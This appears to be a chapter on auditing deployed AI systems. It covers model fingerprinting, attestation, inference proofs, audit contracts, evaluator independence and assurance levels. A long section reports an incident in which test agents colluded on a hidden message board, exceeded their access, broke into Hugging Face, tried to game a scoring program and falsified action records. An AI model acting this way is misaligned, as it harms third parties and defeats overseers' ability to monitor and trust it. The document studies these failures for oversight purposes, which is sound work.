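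Output probabilities are more sensitive to model changes than output text is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly requested a single token and tracked the average probabilities returned with it. This method detected changes as small as one step of extra training, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. But 4 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not supply these probabilities.

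### Fingerprinting the weights

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate their hash, the kind of fingerprint that protects logs from editing. If the company later produces a file with the same hash, it is almost certainly the same file. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at a common precision, so a computer that reads one gigabyte a second would finish the calculation in under three minutes.

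A company can pass a fingerprint check by keeping the audited file on one server and answering customers with a different model on another. Harmless compression also changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch does not prove that the company has switched to a new model.

*TOPLOC* checks the running model more directly by recording a compact fingerprint of its activations as it writes each reply. A checker with its own copy of the model can repeat the calculation and compare the results. In tests, this method detected changes of model, prompt and numerical precision without error, and it needed 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. An outside auditor can use it only if the company provides the weights or lets the auditor run the check on the company's premises.

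### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot normally read or alter. When the program starts, the chip measures the software and signs the result with a secret key. A customer's computer can check the signature with the chipmaker and compare the measurement with that of an approved version.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit on this technology:

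1. The company loads its model into the secure hardware. If the model is too large, the hardware compresses it and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the two versions.
2. The auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. The hardware runs the tests and publishes the result, signed together with the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.
3. When a customer sends a prompt, the hardware checks that the loaded model matches the published fingerprint. It returns the reply with a signed statement linking it to the model and the audit result.

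The company never sees the test questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights. However, the link between the two versions in the first step proves that the compressed model came from the original without proving that it behaves the same way. In the prototype, a compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor (GPU), partly because the two could handle different amounts of text. An auditor should therefore test the version that customers will use.

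The prototype ran on ordinary processors, where 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of ordinary processors without the secure hardware. Most of the expense came from not using a GPU. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a GPU with built-in protection, throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests, and each reply took 16% longer to begin.

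In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected GPUs could not yet work together, which ruled out running the largest models on them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that encrypts the links between several GPUs and attests to the whole system. Developers have their own reasons to adopt such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect customers' data and the company's model weights.

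*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that attackers with physical access to certain machines, including those that use Intel's TDX, can extract the signing key and forge attestations. The Blackwell system relies on TDX for part of its attestation. The party under suspicion in an audit may own the machines, so attestation is more convincing when an independent data centre hosts them.

### Proving that a model produced a reply

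A cryptographic proof lets the customer check which model produced a reply without trusting a chipmaker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that it cannot later match to different weights. With each reply, it can supply a proof that the committed model produced that reply from the customer's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents.

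Sable does not hide the model's weights, which could leak after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only open models for now. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and, according to Solberg, handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. But by default each proof checks only one token, and the proof still passes if a provider cuts a reply short.

The exact arithmetic also changes the model. Sable works only with whole numbers, and its version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. An audit of the original would not fully apply to Sable's version.

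Providers would have to prove only a sample of replies. Suppose a provider uses a substitute for 10% of replies, and an auditor demands proofs for 29 replies chosen at random after the provider has sent them. The chance that all 29 came from the genuine model is 0.9^29, or just under 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the substitution. At 6.4 cents each, the proofs would cost less than $2. The provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose, or it could use the genuine model for those alone.

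A proof about the weights may still leave out the provider's hidden instructions. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is developing proofs that also cover these instructions and the amount of reasoning, without revealing either. One of the paper's main tests took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### When the weights match but the system has changed

Suppose the online marketplace now runs its support assistant on its own servers, using an open model. An auditor plants 3,000 malicious reviews, and the assistant leaks nothing. Six weeks later, staff shorten the system prompt and let the assistant send emails. The fingerprints in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

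| Component | At the audit | Six weeks later | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f2a | 4f2a | Nothing |
| System prompt | 91c7 | d03e | Staff deleted a sentence telling the assistant not to follow instructions in reviews |
| Tools | 6b18 | e5a9 | Staff added a tool that can email any address |
| Filters and settings | c250 | c250 | Nothing |
| Combined fingerprint | a77d | 30bf | Two components |

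The assistant has lost a warning and can now send sellers' records to an attacker. An auditor who checked only the weights would wrongly conclude that the clean result still applied.

The combined fingerprint is a hash of the component fingerprints in a fixed order, so it changes if any component does. Comparing the separate fingerprints then shows which component changed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that an attestation cover the weights, the rules that steer or filter replies, the sampling settings, the serving code and the time. The attestation also needs to cover the tools, because an agent on attested hardware can still acquire new ones unnoticed, as *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns. Each tool's fingerprint should cover its code, description and permissions.

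Some components are awkward to fingerprint. If the system prompt includes today's date, its hash will change every day, so the company should fingerprint the fixed text and log the rest. If another company hosts a tool, that company can change what the tool does without changing the tool's name or address, so the marketplace would have to ask for the tool's own attestation or test it regularly.

The design in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and the prompt with approved versions and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. In its simulation, the check runs only once, when a request arrives, so it could miss a tool that somebody replaced during a long task. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that tools may be safe separately but dangerous together. For example, a tool that looks up sellers' records and a tool that sends emails might each pass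 an audit, but an agent with both can leak the records. A match with the approved versions shows that the combination is the one the auditor saw, but the auditor may not have tested it well.

### When to repeat the audit

With annual audits, a change to the model made at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. Quarterly audits cut this to about six weeks but cost roughly four times as much if the auditor repeats everything. Fixed dates also give a dishonest provider time to restore the approved model before the auditor arrives.

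Continuous monitoring can detect a change within hours, but somebody still has to work out whether the change is dangerous. Monitoring also produces false alarms. A statistical test that wrongly flags an honest provider 5% of the time has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in 12 independent monthly tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with statistics designed to accumulate evidence over time. Comparing configuration fingerprints avoids random errors, but correcting the spelling in a prompt raises the same alarm as adding a new payment tool.

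Brundage and colleagues recommend a combination: periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture; reviews after major events, such as new releases and serious incidents; and automated monitoring for configurations and the behaviour of the service. They also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. A company could agree on triggers like these with its auditor in advance:

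| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | All tests of the model's behaviour |
| Compression of the same model | A sample of the original tests, then the rest if the results differ |
| A change to the system prompt or filters | Tests of the behaviour that the old version controlled |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Security tests of all the tools together |
| A serious incident or near miss | Tests for the same cause, and a review of why the audit missed it |
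| A new attack that works on similar systems | Tests of that attack, even if nothing in the system has changed |
| A fingerprint mismatch that nobody can explain | An investigation, with the affected findings suspended until it ends |

A change to the system does not have to make every finding lapse. If the marketplace added an email tool, its clean result on malicious reviews would lapse, but an earlier finding about how accurately the assistant answers questions on delivery times would probably still hold. Urgent repairs should not have to wait for an auditor. If the marketplace discovers a leak, it should change the prompt or remove the tool immediately, mark the old finding as lapsed, and have the auditor test the repaired system afterwards.

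## Setting the terms of an outside audit

Before an audit begins, the company and the auditor agree on what the auditor may examine and publish. These terms can make a report misleading even if the auditor is honest. Suppose the online marketplace hires an auditor to test its support assistant, but limits the work to questions about delivery times. The auditor runs 3,000 tests and truthfully reports no failures. Customers may conclude that sellers' records are safe, although nobody tested that.

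### What the contract should settle

| Term | How it can make the audit worthless | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The company picks a firm it expects to be lenient | Somebody else assigns the auditor |
| Payment | The auditor expects to lose future work after a harsh report | A fixed fee, ideally from a shared fund |
| Scope | The questions leave out a weakness the company already knows about | The auditor may add questions as evidence comes in |
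| Duration | The work ends before the auditor can follow up a lead | The auditor may extend the work or come back |
| Access | The company selects the records the auditor sees | The auditor draws the samples and checks them for gaps |
| Handling of secrets | The company calls so much secret that the auditor cannot consult other experts | The contract lists the kinds of information that count as secret |
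| Redaction | The company removes the evidence behind an unfavourable finding | The company may remove only listed secrets, and the auditor explains how the cuts affect the conclusions |
| Right to publish | The company blocks the report or delays it until nobody cares | The contract sets a publication date, and the company cannot edit the conclusions |
| Follow-up | Nobody checks whether the company fixed the faults | The auditor retests by a set date and publishes the result |

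The company should still see a draft of the audit report, because an auditor who misreads a log could seriously harm the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company selected.

Outside audits are hard to fund well because the company being audited is often the only party willing to pay. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to provide *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent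 evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that who pays an auditor matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several terms at once, so it cannot show how much the payment alone contributed. Repeating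 a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than repeating an investigation of an AI company.

Brundage and colleagues propose protections for when the company does pay the auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job.

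### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). Two people familiar with the talks said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), they had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

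Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed secret details and evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

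Anthropic's exception for new firms weakens its promise, because new evaluators have the least standing to resist an edit and the most to lose if the company doesn't invite them back. If they need help understanding the models, Anthropic can correct their mistakes without having a veto over their reports.

#### The developers' case for limits

An evaluator with an employee's access may learn how a company trains its models, which a competitor would pay a lot to know. The information could reach the competitor through a published report or an evaluator who later works there. Reuters' sources said the companies were considering having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

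Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that the company gives evaluators deep access because it cannot make everything public.

These are good reasons for some restrictions, but the proposed measures have drawbacks. Employees may be less willing to describe a problem to an evaluator when a manager is listening. A ban on working at two developers would make it harder to compare them, and could leave a small audit firm dependent on one client. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. A ban that applied to individuals might still allow this if the firm had enough staff for four separate teams, but a ban that applied to whole firms would not.

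#### The evaluators' case for editorial freedom

The evidence that shows whether a model is dangerous is often what a company most wants to keep secret. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. If the company makes the final decision on redactions, readers cannot tell whether it removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. That also makes favourable reports less convincing, including those the company did not redact.

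On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that test AI systems, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and be open about their methods, their access and the terms of the work. Under its terms, AI developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Each developer should also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.

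The condition about other business has a precedent in accounting. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it. Accenture may have a similar conflict. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

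#### The terms that followed

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff moved into its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. But it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

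The difference between a veto and a redaction soon proved smaller than it sounds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

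METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. That is much better than redacting evidence without saying so. Still, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those discussed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo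 can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Another clause lets Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo has independent evidence for it. This protects OpenAI from office rumours, but an outsider may most need to hear the things that staff will say and nobody has written down. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

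Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the 12 September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire had reportedly turned down an offer, or at least an approach, from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. This can be read as a sign of Goodfire's independence or of how close the two companies are.

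Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version. A regulator who sees both versions can check whether the company removed only real secrets, without revealing those secrets to competitors.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the investigation that followed shows how such terms work in practice. The break-in happened during a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The case is therefore better evidence about how to investigate an AI incident than about how often products in public use fail.

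The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published about the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and take it offline |
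| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
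| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told the victim the same day and the public a day later. This was far quicker than in the Medicare case, although it was unclear whether any law required a report. Detection was much worse, as Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents behaving this way.

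### Six days on site

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They describe their work and its terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026).

| Term | What the parties agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Payment | METR took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for its analysis |
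| Duration | Two days at first, then two further visits at OpenAI's invitation, for a total of six days |
| Scope | Seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July |
| Access | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, the contents of the main message board, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Limits on access | No use of the main model involved, and no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
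| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |
| Publication | METR published its own report, with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important |

The audit questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, and how they reasoned. The questions also covered whether the agents had hidden their actions or worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage extended, and whether the company's investigation and repairs were adequate.

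The extra visits gave the investigators much more complete evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. From this sample, they estimated that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity. If the work had ended after two days as planned, they would have had to rely on a much smaller selection made by the company under investigation.

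#### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that the agents were more interested in how the test's automatic scoring program worked, because they hoped to trick it, than in stealing the answers. Many had tasks that could not be completed in the way the instructions required. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI analysis identified an interest in the scoring program in 97 and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. It labelled the scoring program as the main motive for about 60. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

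Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of an agent's actions. The cases METR found were small experiments, apparently aimed at deceiving the scoring program rather than people.

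#### What they could not establish

The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that people did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

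The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis, although it saw no specific case of lying. It also pointed out that nobody could have examined so much material in six days without AI. Both points are fair, but using a different model would have removed one source of doubt. OpenAI would understandably not send confidential transcripts to a rival, but it could have let the investigators run another developer's open model on OpenAI's computers, at least to check a sample.

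False records made by the agents also complicated the audit. METR looked for more elaborate tampering and found none, but successful tampering might have left no trace in the transcripts.

OpenAI's redactions affected the evidence more than the conclusions. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the report.

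### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR's and describes what the company's staff did. It includes the first signs in May, the failure to stop the tests, the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July, and the company's plans for repairs. METR wrote much less about the company but examined the agents' reasoning and cooperation in more detail.

The two reports also differ in emphasis. OpenAI's introduction describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test, while METR's evidence suggests that many agents had given up on solving it and were trying to fake success. The accounts are compatible, because OpenAI later discusses cheating on tests as a common problem, but someone who read only the introduction would get a milder impression.

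OpenAI disclosed more about the main model's training than METR's report did. It said it had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which helps explain what happened. METR's report notes that OpenAI had removed some context about the model's training. Unlike the company itself, an outside investigator has to ask before publishing the company's confidential information.

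Neither report was a check on the other. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover confirming OpenAI's claims. OpenAI used METR's work in its own analysis and had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

This left OpenAI alone to explain why the tests continued after staff had seen agents breaking out of their limits in May, June and early July. OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response. This account may well be true, but the agreed scope prevented an outside investigator from testing it by reading the staff's messages and asking who knew what.

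### Objections to the investigators' independence

METR itself raised one of the main objections. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. These considerations affected its judgement while it drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

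Taking no fee does not make an investigator fully independent. METR needs access to do its work, and the companies decide whether to grant it. A legal right of access would reduce the pressure this creates, because a company could not respond to an unwelcome report by refusing access next time.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the broader criticism that the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share staff, board members and charitable donors with one another and with the AI industry. For example, one METR board member had earlier advised Transluce, and the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight had worked at OpenAI.

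In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's own conflict-of-interest standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot prevent a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator could meet the standard while hoping for a well-paid job at the company under review.

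Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Evaluators could disclose job offers and past consulting, and agree not to join a company for a year or two after evaluating it. Shared backgrounds are harder to avoid. Few people know how to investigate the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned at an AI company. Excluding them all would leave the work to people who might miss problems.

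METR's record offers some reassurance. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR's published review concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later, so one harsh review did not end the relationship. But this is a single case, and it does not show how METR would treat a finding that threatened a product launch.

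*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the state of the science as well as the independence of the field. Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can be wrong if its test measures the wrong thing.

### How much assurance the investigation gave

Readers often can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, because both may end with a statement that the auditor found no serious problems. Labelling each audit with one of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would make the difference visible.

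| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of practice in January 2026, and the proposed minimum for all developers of advanced models |
| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
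| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

As with access, a more thorough audit is not always worth the cost. The audit report should state how thorough the audit was next to its conclusion, so that readers do not mistake a limited check for a thorough one.

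The METR and Redwood investigation fits AAL-1 best, though parts of it went further. The investigators read unredacted transcripts, spoke to staff and tested whether their dataset was complete, which reduced how much they had to trust OpenAI. But OpenAI set the dates and supplied every record. The investigators relied on its statement that the transcripts were unredacted, and on its explanations of several things they could not inspect. They also did not examine the company's management or safeguards, which an AAL-2 audit would require.

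This placement is approximate, because Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for audits of a company's safety and security practices, whereas METR investigated one event. The narrow scope was sensible for six days of work. A later audit could have started from METR's findings and examined why the warnings in May and June did not stop the tests.

The newer arrangements may get closer to AAL-2. METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools and talk to employees, and a longer stay lets them compare the company's written policies with what people do. Heavy redaction reduces what the public can verify, but it does not lower the level of assurance the auditor reaches.

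### Who should do the work

| | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The widest, and available every day | They know the systems well but may share their colleagues' assumptions | Their employer controls their pay and promotion |
| Private auditors | Whatever the contract allows | They can specialise in testing AI and compare several companies | They may depend on fees, future access or job prospects |
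| Government evaluators | Whatever a law or voluntary agreement allows | They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | They do not need the company's money, but ministers can influence their priorities |

Internal auditors are the only group that can watch a system continuously. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff could study everything from May onwards, while METR could not. But OpenAI had seen the early signs and let the tests continue. An internal team is more useful if it reports to the board, because the managers who run the tests then cannot suppress its findings.

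Private auditors can obtain very good access without a legal right to it. In METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026, each company provided its most capable internal model and the model's unedited reasoning. METR said that, apart from cuts noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But participation was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have declined.

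Access is also of limited use to evaluators who do not know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability is a problem for investigations like METR's because OpenAI withdrew the main model from research use after the incident, so outsiders cannot rerun what it did.

Government evaluators are well suited to questions that involve state secrets. A private firm may not know whether a model's advice on a biological weapon is accurate, and should not be able to find out easily. Governments can also require cooperation if legislators give them the power, though they struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

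A government evaluator can face political pressure even if it takes no money from companies. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's duties include both testing models and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An organisation that has to defend an industry abroad may find it awkward to publish a damning report about one of that industry's largest companies.

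No single group has everything an audit needs, so it makes sense to combine several. Internal staff can monitor the system and preserve the records, a private auditor can test the company's claims, and a government evaluator can handle the classified questions and check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless or biased work.

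### What laws and pledges require

The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exemption is practical while few evaluators have the necessary skills, but a company that offers unattractive terms may also find that nobody suitable applies.

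The Code's requirement concerns the model more than the company, so an evaluator could satisfy it by testing for dangerous abilities without asking how staff respond to a warning. The AI Act separately allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied.

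California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must describe their approach to using outside evaluators and state how much those evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Customers can compare these disclosures, but a developer can report that outsiders played little or no part.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge by companies, and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. Anthropic describes the commitment as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording leaves open who chooses them, what they can see and whether they can publish an unfavourable finding.

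OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, even though the agreements fell short of Altman's own pledge. A company can keep a loosely worded promise with almost any audit, so a useful mandate would have to specify the audit's terms as well as require one.

Customers can set some of those terms without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. A hospital group or a bank could do the same by buying only from developers that provide a recent audit report stating its scope, its level of assurance, who paid for it and what the developer removed from it.

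## Whether disclosure and audits give good reason for trust

A hospital that obtains an audit report still has to decide how far to believe it. *Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something could go wrong, and *trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves that reliance. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which people cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they form an impression from cues such as accuracy figures or a certificate. They act on the system's mistakes if that impression is too good and miss its benefits if it is too bad.

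A practice can change how trustworthy a system is without changing how much people trust it, or the reverse. If an online marketplace takes the email tool away from its support assistant and tells nobody, the assistant becomes safer but customers trust it no more. If the marketplace puts an "independently audited" badge on its website after an audit that covered only questions about delivery times, customers may trust the assistant more even though it hasn't changed.

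There is some evidence that openness can improve the underlying system. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Most studies of trust instead measure how people feel about a system after learning that someone has checked it.

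### What people say would raise their trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They asked whether eight safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed. Assurance by an independent third party had the least support, at 74%, and the right to keep one's data out of the system had the most, at 86%. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, average agreement rose from 72% to 80% in two years.

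These are stated attitudes, and the respondents did not have to pay more for an audited product or wait longer for it. Their reported behaviour is a reason for caution, because 54% were wary of trusting AI but 66% used it regularly. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it. KPMG, which sells audits, helped to fund the survey, though the university says it conducted the research independently.

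People may also distrust whoever does the checking. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that critics of the industry distrust some evaluators because of their ties to AI companies. In interviews about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

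### Experiments with certificates

Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. However, a 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues found no effect. Tausch and colleagues discuss one explanation, which is that a label may increase trust in a system that people doubt but add little once they consider it trustworthy enough.

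Tausch and colleagues then ran an experiment with 520 people online. The participants imagined that they had inherited money and could let their bank's adviser invest some of it. The researchers divided them into four groups:

- One group had an automated adviser and no information about its quality.
- Another learned that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser's processes as unbiased.
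- Another learned that a mathematical proof showed the automated adviser would take their investment preferences into account.
- The last group had a certified human adviser.

The participants decided how much to invest and rated their trust in the adviser. Afterwards they learned that the investment had succeeded or failed.

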